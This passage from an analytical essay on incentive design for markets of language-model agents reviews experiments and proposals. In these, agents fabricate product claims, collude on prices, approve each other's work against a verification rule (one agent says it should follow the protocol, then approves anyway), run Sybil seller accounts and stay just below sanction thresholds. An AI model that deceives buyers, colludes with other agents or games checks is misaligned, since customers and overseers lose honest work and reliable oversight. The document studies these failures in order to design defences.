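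The placebo changed fabrication by no more than four percentage points, and adding the penalty to the placebo made almost no difference. With the lasting reflection note, fabrication in group D was 57 and 62 points lower than in group B for the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama's rate settled at about 20 per cent and Gemma's at 16. When the note disappeared after each fall, agents started fabricating again as soon as their reputations recovered.

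Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest rather than obedience. The four groups cannot establish this, because the reflection note also contained an order to undo a change and the placebo did not. Separating the two explanations would require a fifth group that received the same order when its reputation had not fallen. Another result suggests that the order mattered. When the prompt in every round included an explanation that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, agents often wrote about correcting themselves, but fabrication stayed near 50 per cent. With the reflection note, it fell to between 6 and 31 per cent.

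The platform might be satisfied if the seller obeys the note, but the seller's owner controls the prompt and decides whether to include it. The owner has a reason to include the note if complaints reduce its sales, and a reason to leave it out if lying is still profitable.

### Defects that stay hidden

CARP's assumptions are most doubtful for work such as security reviews, where a defect may stay hidden for years. Suppose a reviewer lets a back door through every time and 1 per cent of customers eventually notice. By the equation above, its complaint rate is 1 per cent, lower than an honest reviewer's 5 per cent. A reviewer that harms every customer stays within the tolerance band if fewer than 7.5 per cent of them complain. Raising the severity does not help, because it multiplies the excess over that band, which is zero.

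Customers who notice they have been cheated may still not punish the seller. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents act as experts and clients for 16 rounds. An expert could give a client with a serious problem a cheap treatment that did not solve it, and charge for the expensive one. The client could then tell from its earnings that the treatment had failed. Experts instructed to maximise their own earnings cheated almost every time, yet clients kept coming back when prices were low. Clients earned an average of $55 per market when they could recognise individual experts, compared with $160 when they could not. They would have earned about $102 if they had all stayed out of the market.

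When experts had no stated objective, letting clients recognise them raised clients' earnings from $103 to $184, so the effect of reputation was inconsistent. In one-round markets, making experts liable for solving the problem brought every client into the market. This rule ended inadequate treatment by forbidding it, but enforcing the rule requires someone who can tell what treatment the client needed.

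The assumption that enough sellers are honest can fail too, especially when many agents run on the same model. Suppose nearly all the shop's reviewers skim the code and each draws complaints from 12 per cent of customers. The platform would treat 12 per cent as the rate for honest work and, with the same margin, would not penalise any rate up to 18 per cent. Honest reviewers may also draw more complaints than careless ones. If a careful reviewer delays releases and 10 per cent of customers complain about the delays, CARP penalises that reviewer but not the careless one that lets back doors through.

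The loss of detection is equally hard to estimate. Yang and colleagues assume a rate at which complaints decline as reputation rises, because a platform that never sees which buyers were misled cannot estimate that rate from complaints. They suggest that future work use audits to measure it. For security reviews, audits would be more useful as a replacement for complaints. The shop could have a second team re-examine a random sample of reviews, or it could plant known flaws and count how many each reviewer finds. Like a stake, the penalty for a missed flaw would then have to be large enough to make up for the reviews that nobody audits.

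The shop cannot use audits to penalise a reviewer for missing a kind of defect that the auditors also miss. For that part of the work, the shop has the same problem as Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner, and a bonus for anything it can measure, such as fast reviews or few complaints, could make that part worse. The shop would do better to pay a flat fee, supply the computing and limit what the reviewed code can access.

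## Collusion and multiple identities

A second team can catch a careless reviewer only if the two teams have not agreed to pass each other's work. Incentive compatibility ensures that no agent gains by changing its report or action while the others keep theirs. But two agents that change theirs together may both gain, so incentive compatibility does not rule out collusion.

In the earlier second-price auction, the agents with costs of $4 and $6 could raise the fee from $6 to $8.90 by having the $6 agent bid $8.90. The $6 agent gives up no profit by bidding falsely, because it would have lost the auction anyway. It also cannot gain by breaking the deal, since it could win only at a loss. If the $4 agent returns the favour in a later auction, both profit without exchanging money.

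The deal is harder to keep if the shop pays the winner its own bid. The $4 agent would then bid $8.90 itself, and the $6 agent could undercut it at $8.80 and gain $2.80. Whether the $6 agent undercuts depends on what it expects to lose later.

### When collusion sustains itself

Suppose two review agents compete for the shop's work every week. If both quote a high price, each owner earns $10 a week. An agent that undercuts the other earns $18 that week, but the other then competes in every later week, and each earns $4. Let δ be the weight an owner gives to income one week later. Colluding forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Collusion pays at least as well when

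δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

which here is (18 − 10) / (18 − 4), or about 0.57. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove that this condition is exact for two sellers who punish undercutting in this way. Both owners must meet it, so one impatient owner is enough to end the collusion.

Punishment also requires the other agent to notice. If it detects undercutting with probability *ρ*, the threshold becomes

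δ ≥ (deviation − collusive) / [(deviation − collusive) + *ρ*(collusive − competitive)]

With *ρ* at one half, the review agents need a *δ* of at least 0.73. The shop can therefore make collusion harder by keeping bids and awards secret. Public records that help customers catch violations may also help colluders watch one another.

Collusion can be easier when agents share a model. Undercutting earns $18 only if the other agent holds its price, and two copies of one model that see the same market may well cut their prices in the same week. If half of one agent's cuts coincided with a cut by the other, undercutting would earn $11 on average, and the threshold would fall to about 0.14. Collusion also depends on memory, because an agent with no record of last week's prices cannot punish a cut.

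### How much differences between agents help

Keppo and colleagues tested the theory with language-model agents that set prices for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs per setting. Most of the agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompts gave patient agents a δ of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a δ of 0.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
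| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| A 32-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set a price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

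"Fragile" may be too strong a word for these results. In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, prices were 57 per cent above the competitive level with two patient agents and still 36 per cent above it when one was short-sighted. The table also compares every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. For five sellers, the paper's demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31, so their average final price of $1.51 was about 15 per cent above that level.

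Language models sometimes drive prices down rather than up. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a year of competition among five firms whose customers each compared three prices. Firms running on Gemini 3 Flash undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 87 per cent went bankrupt. Every firm running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived.

High prices also do not prove that agents are enforcing a deal. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. Of nine models that set prices from a prompt alone, only one punished the cut. When the other models' prices looked collusive, the cause was mostly a fixed habit, such as anchoring on the size of the currency unit. Hiding bids could break up an enforced cartel, but it would not stop an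 agent from overpricing out of habit.

### Warnings, fines and suspensions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sanctions reduce collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products, so they could collude without communicating by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the firms in three same-model and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. The firms had no rules in the first condition and a ban on collusion in their prompts in the second.

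In the third condition, a program looked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, and applied increasingly severe sanctions:

1. A warning cost the firm nothing.
2. A fine took 35 per cent of the round's profit, rising to 75 and then 100 per cent for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
3. A suspension stopped the firm from producing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

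Firms that changed their behaviour for two rounds could earn a credit that reduced their fines.

| Share of runs with | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. The firms therefore seem to have responded largely to penalties they had received, not just the threat of them.

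The two review agents show why the fines had to rise. Each earns $10 by colluding and $4 by competing. If the program catches every violation, a 35 per cent fine leaves a colluder with $6.50, so collusion still pays, but a 75 per cent fine leaves only $2.50. If it catches only half the violations, even a 100 per cent fine leaves an average of $5, which is more than an agent earns by competing.

The drop in severe collusion may overstate the benefit to customers, because the program that imposed the fines used the same measures the researchers used to score collusion. Two firms could keep prices high and still get a good score by cutting their output of both products equally. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but the fines account for some of that. The firms also received a notice each round with their status and advice on recovery, so some of the effect may have come from the advice.

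Pairs of agents running on different models colluded about as much as pairs running on the same model. This fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that differences in goals and information weaken collusion but differences in model size do not. A shop that buys its agents from several AI companies therefore shouldn't count on that variety to prevent collusion.

Written bans on collusion have had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above the unit cost of $1. In the Cournot market, a ban raised GPT-5 Mini's average collusion score from 2.9 to 3.6 out of a maximum of 4. The games and the wording differed, so an operator would have to test a ban in its own market.

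### Agents that approve each other's work

Collusion can outlast the payoff that produced it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used pairs of agents that each checked a piece of code for bugs and then judged whether the other had done its check correctly. The rule allowed an agent to approve the other's work only after seeing the complete log of that work. But the agents could only exchange messages of up to 200 characters, and the logs were at least 2,000 characters long, so any approval broke the rule.

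Each agent earned 10 points if its verdict was correct and another 10 if its partner judged its work correctly. Most work was good, so approving it usually earned points. After a pair had approved each other's work twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents then approved.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
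|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6-Luna's declines after the notice and the unexplained penalty were not statistically significant. The audit message, which named the violation, had a clear effect only on GPT-6-Luna.

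Mutual approval remained profitable despite the penalty, so the penalty's failure does not show that the agents ignored their payoffs. Suppose 90 per cent of the work is correct. With the penalty, each agent earns an average of 8 points if both approve and 2 if both reject. An agent that rejects while its partner approves earns 10. An agent acting alone therefore does better by rejecting, even though both earn more when they both approve than when they both reject. Under the condition for sustaining collusion, mutual approval can last if δ is at least (10 − 8) / (10 − 2), or 0.25. Mutual approval would earn less than mutual rejection only if the penalty exceeded 16 points.

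Payoffs don't explain as easily why agents kept approving after the reward stopped. Approval no longer earned anything, and the rule still required them to reject. Pairs that had never received a reward followed the rule every time, so the reward had started the practice, but the agents' memory kept it going. One DeepSeek agent noted that the reward had ended and that it should still follow the protocol, then approved anyway.

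Changing a payoff is therefore not enough to change the behaviour of agents that also rely on a record of their past actions. An operator that withdraws a bad incentive may also need to clear that record, and clearing only part of it may not work. GPT-6-Luna stopped approving when it lost its past messages, but DeepSeek kept approving after losing any one part of its memory.

After one agent was replaced and the reward stopped, the remaining agent still approved between 56 and 99 per cent of its new partner's work, depending on the model, while the newcomer approved none. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to approve too. Mutual approval returned within five rounds in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model.

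The practice ended when Cahyono made the rule possible to follow by letting the agents send complete logs. Cahyono also planted faults in one agent's work, and agents that had been approving without logs accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The violation disappeared partly by definition, since approval based on a complete log doesn't break the rule, but the rejections show that the agents were using the evidence.

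These agents' behavior was closer to a shared shortcut than to a conspiracy. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked whether the partner had sent its complete log, and the partner would lose 10 points for a truthful "no". None of the 60 answers was a lie. Before punishing such a pair, the shop should check whether agents can follow its rule.

### Paying colluders to report one another

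Fines work only if someone detects the collusion, and the colluders themselves have the best evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, propose a deposit that gives them a reason to hand it over. Each agent posts an *honesty deposit*, *H*, when it joins. The first colluder to make a valid report gets its own deposit back and receives the deposits of the others. With *n* colluders who each gain *G* from the scheme, reporting pays at least as well as continuing when

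(*n* − 1) × *H* ≥ *G*

Suppose the two review agents have a δ of 0.9. Colluding forever is worth $100 to each and competing is worth $40, so the deposit must be at least $60. If five agents each gained the same $60 from colluding, a deposit of $15 would be enough, because the reporter would collect four deposits. Larger groups are therefore easier to break up.

The colluders might respond by demanding deposits of their own, which a traitor would lose. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by hiding the reporter's identity with a cryptographic signature that could have come from any agent in the system. With ten agents, they put the chance of guessing the reporter at 10 per cent. But the colluders know who was in the scheme, and if there were only two, the one that did not report knows that the other did.

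In a simulation of the scheme, ten agents chose tasks from a shared pool and could collude by hogging tasks or blocking others. A task paid 100 units. Without a deposit, every agent given the chance colluded. At the lowest randomness setting, a deposit of 1,000 stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro agents from colluding, while stopping DeepSeek V3.2 agents took 2,000.

Each part of the scheme seemed to reduce collusion. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward for reporting raised GPT-5.4's collusion rate from 53 to 67 per cent. With a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's rate from 63 to 85 per cent.

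The deposits that worked were far smaller than the theory requires in the worst case, where two colluders take all 1,000 tasks. That deposit would be 50,000 if the task fees were pure profit. The colluders' actual gains may have been much smaller, or the rules may have discouraged the agents regardless of the amounts. In a related test with robot arms, agents that had read the rules made a point of saying they were not colluding.

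A reward for reporting also creates a reason to make false accusations. To discourage them, Liu and colleagues require each reporter to post a second deposit, also equal to *H*, which it loses if the system's manager rejects the report. Suppose an agent falsely accuses *m* others and the manager believes it with probability *p*. Its expected gain is

*p* × *mH* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

A false accusation is profitable on average when *p*, the chance that the manager is fooled, is greater than 1/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of agents accused. The threshold is one half for accusing one agent and one fifth for accusing four. The size of the deposit, *H*, doesn't affect whether lying is profitable, because *H* multiplies both the reward and the penalty, although Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes lying unprofitable. The deposit should instead grow with the number of agents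 the reporter accuses.

The manager checks a report by watching whether the accused agents then behave as predicted. This check could fail if honest agents look coordinated, as copies of one model might when they all react to the same news. The simulation did not test that risk, because the manager correctly rejected the false reports. False accusers earned about 6,000 units, compared with about 7,000 for honest agents.

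Another limit of the scheme is that colluders have no financial reason to come forward once the damage begins. Liu and colleagues pay nothing for reports made after that point, because agents could otherwise profit from collusion and then collect a reward for exposing it.

### One controller with many identities

Some apparent groups of colluders are *Sybil identities*, accounts that look independent but have a single controller, which may be a person, company or agent. They don't need an agreement or punishment to hold them together. Rewarding one identity for informing on another doesn't work either, because the forfeited deposit goes back to the same controller.

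Karten and colleagues tested such identities in a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language-model agents. One controller ran 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. Its accounts offered only poor cars but advertised them as better ones, and they used different writing styles so that the listings did not look alike. When an account's reputation fell below 0.3, the controller replaced the account with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8.

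The controller of the false sellers received less than 5 per cent of sellers' revenue when it ran three of them, and between 10 and 17 per cent when it ran nine, depending on the buyers' model. Its revenue share rose roughly in line with the number of accounts it ran but stayed far below its share of the sellers. Buyers also became more cautious, and bids fell from about 10 to 6 per round. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences between models mean little.

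Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the false sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but ordinary buyers did not use this difference consistently. Prompting buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation cut the controller's revenue share by about 30 per cent when the controller ran six sellers. In a separate experiment, training raised a small model's detection rate from 88 to 92 per cent.

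### Which payments reward splitting

Whether extra identities are profitable depends on the payment rule. Suppose an owner earns *f*(*q*) for *q* units of work under one name. If the owner divides the work equally among *k* names, the total is *k* × *f*(*q*/*k*). Splitting is profitable when this total exceeds *f*(*q*) by more than the cost of the extra accounts.

Suppose an owner does ten reviews for the shop. At $1 per review, it earns $10 however many names it uses. If the shop pays each agent $5 for its first review and $1 for each later one, the owner earns $14 under one name and $50 under ten. A $20 bonus for each agent that completes ten reviews favors using one name, since the owner loses the bonus if it splits the reviews among several.

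| Payment or penalty | Does splitting help the owner? |
|---|---|
| Fixed price per unit of work | No |
| Higher pay for an agent's first jobs | Yes |
| Bonus for a large volume of work | No, it costs the owner the bonus |
| Free credits or tokens for each new agent | Yes, each name gets its own |
| Separate payment for each forecast | Yes, copies of one forecast earn several payments |
| Market scoring rule | No, several small changes earn the same as one large change |
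| Second-price auction for one job | No |
| VCG payments for jobs that are valuable only together | Yes |
| Warning before the first fine | Yes, each name gets its own warning |
| Stake proportional to the money handled | No |
| Fixed stake for each agent | No, the owner must lock up more money |

In the single-job auction, the other bids set the winner's fee, so an owner that submits a second bid under another name can lower its own fee but not raise it.

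The result changes when jobs depend on each other. In the earlier example, a code change and a database update were worth $3 together and nothing separately. Suppose one owner is the only supplier of both and has almost no costs. If it uses one account, it receives the $3 that its work adds. If it uses two accounts, one for each job, each appears essential and receives $3, so the owner collects $6 for the same work. A rule can therefore reward an owner for lying about how many agents it has, even when no agent gains by lying about its costs.

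Voting has a similar weakness if each account gets one vote, though not if votes are proportional to stakes. The shop could remove most of these gains by counting all of an owner's accounts together, but it would have to know who owns them. If it doesn't know, it could charge a non-refundable fee for each new account. With the $5 payment for a first review, each extra account gains the owner $4, so a fee above $4 would make splitting unprofitable. An honest newcomer would also have to pay the fee, which would use up most of its earnings from its first review.

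## One job under a price, a stake, a budget and a forecast

A fee for each new account discourages an owner from splitting work among several accounts, but it does not give anyone a reason to do the work well. Prices, stakes, budgets and forecasts can all affect how well an agent works, and they are easiest to compare on a single job.

Suppose the shop hires an agent to update its payment software. Careful work costs the agent's owner $3 in computing and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Careless work costs $1 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Each failure costs the shop $50, so careful work cuts its average loss from $10 to $2.50. That $7.50 saving is well worth the extra $2 in computing, but none of it goes to the owner, who pays the $2.

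The table shows what the owner earns on average under different rules.

| Rule | Careful work | Careless work |
|---|---|---|
| $6 on delivery | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 on success | $2.70 | $3.80 |
| $6 on success, $10 stake | $2.20 | $1.80 |
| The same, but the shop discovers only half of failures | $2.60 | $3.40 |
| $6 on success, $2 spending cap | Impossible | $3.80 |
| $6 on success, $4 spending cap | $2.70 | $3.80 |
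| $6 on success, shop rejects risky work unpaid | $2.70 | −$1.00 |

### Why the price alone falls short

Careful work raises the owner's chance of being paid by 15 percentage points. At $6 that is worth only 90 cents, less than the extra $2 it costs. Careful work would earn the owner more only if the payment exceeded $13.33. At that payment, the shop would spend an average of $12.67 on pay and lose $2.50 to failures, or $15.17 in total. Careless work at $6 costs the shop $14.80, so it would do better to accept careless work.

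A stake gets the same effort for less money. An owner that fails now loses its stake as well as the $6. Careful work is the better choice for the owner when those two add up to more than $13.33, so the stake must be above about $7.33. At that level the job costs the shop $7.83 on average, if the shop keeps forfeited stakes.

If the shop discovers only half of failures and pays for the rest, the minimum stake rises to about $20.67. A careful owner still earns $2.33 per job on average at that stake, because the larger stake is lost less often. But the owner must lock up nearly three times as much money, and one unlucky job can wipe out the profit from many good ones.

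Some proposals make it likely that failures will go undiscovered. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) combines a stake with a rule that a task counts as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period. A panel of people or AI agents settles disputes that software cannot. To challenge a result, the customer must post a bond equal to the stake, so raising the stake also raises the cost of a challenge. If customers then report fewer failures, the stake has to rise again to compensate.

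### Caps and forecasts

A $2 spending cap rules out careful work, while a $4 cap doesn't change the owner's choice. The $2 cap can even prevent a stake from working when it otherwise would. With a $21 stake and half of failures discovered, the owner would choose careful work if the cap allowed it. Because the cap leaves only careless work or declining the job, the owner chooses careless work, which still earns it $2.30.

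If the shop instead supplies the computing as a budget, and the owner cannot resell what is left, carelessness saves the owner nothing, so even a $1 payment on success favours careful work. The shop itself pays the $3 for computing, and its average cost, including failures, is $6.45.

A forecast changes which work the shop accepts. Suppose an accurate forecaster examines the finished update, and the shop rejects, without pay, any work with more than a 10 per cent chance of failure. Careful work has a 5 per cent risk and passes, while careless work has a 20 per cent risk and is rejected, so its owner loses the $1 spent on it. Careful work is then more profitable without a stake.

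An imperfect forecaster can still make care the better choice. If it passes all careful work, it needs to reject only about 23 per cent of careless work. If it wrongly rejects a tenth of careful work, it needs to reject about 35 per cent of careless work. Compared with paying $6 on success and getting careless work, accurate forecasts save the shop $6.60 a job, which is the most the shop should pay for them.

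The shop also has to score the forecaster, but it never learns how rejected updates would have performed in use. It could test a random sample of them in a copy of its system. It must give up the right to use rejected work. Otherwise, it could overstate the risk of a good update, reject it, and then use it without paying.

| Tool | What someone must observe | What it changes | Who bears the risk | Typical failure |
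|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on success | Whether the job succeeded | The reward for success | The owner risks its fee, and the shop most of the damage | The reward is too small to pay for care |
| Stake | Whether the job failed, and whose agent did it | The owner's loss from failure | The owner, even if it was careful | Failures go undiscovered, or good owners cannot afford the deposit |
| Budget | Computing used | Which actions the agent can afford | The shop, if the agent cuts corners | The cap is too low for careful work |
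| Forecast | The finished work, and later results to score the forecaster | Whether the shop accepts and pays | The owner if good work is rejected, the shop if bad work passes | The forecaster misses the same faults as the agent |

These results assume that whoever chooses the level of effort picks the more profitable one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested language models in supply-chain bargaining and found that this depends on the model. With the least capable group of models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money in 22.4 per cent of agreed deals under one set of conditions. With the most capable group, this never happened. A shop that deals with weaker agents should therefore set its stake well above the break-even point, or rely on owners to choose how their agents work.

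### Equal budgets in *Virtual Agent Economies*

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, consider how to design a whole market of agents. One proposal gives every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents spend at auctions for shared resources such as computing power and datasets. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division of resources passes his *envy test* if no one would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own.

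Suppose the shop and a research laboratory start with 100 credits each, and each values a leftover credit at 1. The shop values a block of computing time at 60 and a dataset at 30. The laboratory values them at 40 and 50. If both bid honestly in second-price auctions, the shop gets the computing time for 40 and the laboratory gets the dataset for 30. The shop values its own purchase and leftover credits at 120, and would value the laboratory's at 100. The laboratory also prefers what it has to what the shop has, so the result passes the test.

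Now suppose the shop's agent misjudges the dataset and bids only 5 for it. The laboratory pays 5 and keeps 95 credits, so the laboratory's share is now worth 125 to the shop. The shop started with the same money and paid the same price for its computing time, but it would now prefer the laboratory's share to its own.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides evidence of a similar problem in bargaining. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget, and Claude agents bought and sold belongings on their behalf without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, it gave each person an even chance of having Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

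For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller and for $65, to the same buyer, when Opus was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

The participants did not notice the gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. If owners do not notice such losses, they will not replace the agents that cause them.

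Other experiments had similar results. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found clear financial disparities when a strong agent negotiated with a weak one, and in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) the gaps between models widened as markets became more complex. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies others have suggested: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. According to the paper, neither is likely to solve the problem easily.

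Auction prices may be unreliable. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put language-model agents in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers. The agents' prices stayed further from the level where supply meets demand than people's prices do in such experiments.

### How closed the market should be

Tomašev and colleagues also ask how far events in an agent economy should be able to affect the human economy, a property they call *permeability*. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused share prices to collapse suddenly. A separate currency for agents could help contain such a crash. If the shop's agents traded in credits that bought only computing time, a collapse in the credits' value might halt the shop's updates but could not empty its bank account.

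A completely closed economy would be useless, as they point out, because its work could never reach anyone outside. It would also give outside firms no reason to supply agents, since those firms pay for computing in dollars. Every exchange between credits and dollars therefore makes the market more useful but less contained.

A closed economy can also stall on its own. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a Nepalese town in which 100 language-model agents earned wages and ran businesses for up to 26 simulated weeks. The total amount of money was fixed, and it largely stopped circulating. The agents changed the prices of only 0.3 per cent of 3,981 menu items. When 20 agents each received 5,000 rupees, 96.7 per cent of the money was still unspent 311 time steps later. Changing the language model affected every measured outcome, so agents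 using other models might spend more. But equal starting budgets cannot distribute resources fairly if the agents do not use them.

*Virtual Agent Economies* contains no market, simulation or experiment. It cites early designs such as Agent Exchange and recommends supervised pilot schemes on limited problems, such as managing a university campus's energy supply.

### Layers of protection in *Distributional AGI Safety*

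Several of the same researchers later applied these ideas to a particular danger. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a group of agents. No single agent would have all the necessary skills, but the group could cover them by passing work between agents. Testing each agent separately might then miss what the group could do.

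The proposal has four layers of protection: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation. The market rules would require agents to put up a stake for high-consequence tasks, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found them malicious or negligent. Agents would also pay for harm to others. For example, an agent that added repetitive entries to a shared database would pay a higher fee, because such entries make everyone's searches worse. "Circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when it became dangerously unstable.

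The layers protect well only if they tend to fail in different cases. If two checks each miss 20 per cent of violations, 4 per cent get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 15 per cent do when the mistakes overlap as much as Llama's and DeepSeek's did in Kota's experiment.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that competition could drive out safer agents, because safety checks cost money. In the payment job, suppose agents compete on price and receive their bids only if they succeed. A careless agent breaks even at $1.25 and a careful one at $3.16, so the careless one wins. A $7.33 stake was enough when the shop paid a fixed $6, but competition pushes the price lower, so the stake must exceed about $9.67 before the careful agent can underbid the careless one. They suggest a safety certificate that lets agents charge more. A reliable certificate would be worth up to $7.50 a job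 to the shop.

Limited experiments have tested some of these measures. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated markets of scripted agents, some honest and some deceptive or exploitative. They measured "toxicity", the average estimated chance that an accepted interaction was harmful, and charged agents for causing harm. Raising this charge from zero to its maximum reduced the agents' combined earnings from 262 to −68 units but left toxicity at 0.315.

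This result is little evidence of whether such charges work. As Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge, the agents followed fixed scripts, so they could not become more careful in response. The earnings figure also leaves out the losses of the people harmed, and at the maximum charge both agents in an interaction paid for the whole harm, so it was paid for twice. In a related simulation, combining the charge with an adaptive standard for accepting interactions reduced toxicity by 34 per cent.

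Their headline finding, that strict rules cut earnings by 40 per cent without improving safety, is also hard to interpret. The market with strict rules had different payoffs from the market without rules, and more of its agents behaved badly. A cleaner comparison changed only the transaction tax. Raising it from zero to 30 per cent nearly halved earnings, and toxicity rose slightly. The simulation software includes stakes, but the researchers did not test their effect separately.

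In another of these markets, some agents deliberately stayed just below the level of harm that would get them suspended. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate this and recommend keeping the triggers for intervention secret. But a stake deters an owner only if the owner knows what would forfeit it. So the shop could publish what it forbids and keep secret how and when it checks.

*Distributional AGI Safety* is a proposal, and it says many of its measures "are yet to be fully developed in practice". It also warns that whoever gains control of the central identity, monitoring and penalty systems could switch them off or use them against others.

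### Separated powers in *AgentCity*

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides control among three branches to reduce that danger. Agents vote on how to break up the work and what terms to attach, and the results become smart contracts. Software carries out the contracts. People judge suspected violations and can freeze an agent or take its stake. Every agent is registered to a human owner, who bears the penalties.

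The design includes most of the tools in the worked example. Agents post a stake when they join, and more money stays locked up for each task until someone has verified the result. Task budgets follow the same conservation rule as in Ye and Tan's contracts. Agents bid for tasks, and each bid receives a score:

0.6 × reputation × match with the required skills + 0.4 × (1 − price / task budget)

Suppose the payment job has a $10 budget, both agents have the right skills and each agent's reputation equals its success rate. If both bid their break-even prices, with no stakes or fees, the careful agent wins by 0.844 to 0.830. But if the shop catches only half of the failures, the reputations become 0.975 and 0.90, and the careless agent wins by 0.896 to 0.862. So careful agents score higher only if the checks behind their reputations catch enough failures.

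*AgentCity*'s rule for setting stakes requires the expected penalty for misconduct to exceed the gain, but it does not account for honest failures. If the job pays $6 on success, carelessness gains the owner $1.10 and leads to failure 20 per cent of the time, so any stake above $5.50 would satisfy the rule. But careless work would still pay better than careful work until the stake exceeded $7.33.

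Owners with several accounts can abuse the voting, since each agent gets one vote regardless of its stake. The system checks for groups whose rankings of the proposals are suspiciously similar, but Ruan and Zhang concede that small groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, may go undetected.

Under the default settings, the central treasury would also run a deficit, taking in $51,000 a month and paying out $98,700. Ruan and Zhang expect the people in charge to correct this by adjusting the settings, which could mean higher fees or smaller rewards for good work.

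The paper reports only a pilot with five agents and imitation contracts, which showed that the experiment was feasible. It gives predictions, but no results, for a full test with 200 agents that would compare no rules, rules in prompts, enforced contracts and the complete system. Even the full test would replace the human judges with a program that follows fixed rules, and it would assume that the agents that run the voting and draft the contracts are honest. Its test of voting fraud would use five agents that submit identical rankings, which is the easiest kind of coordination to detect.
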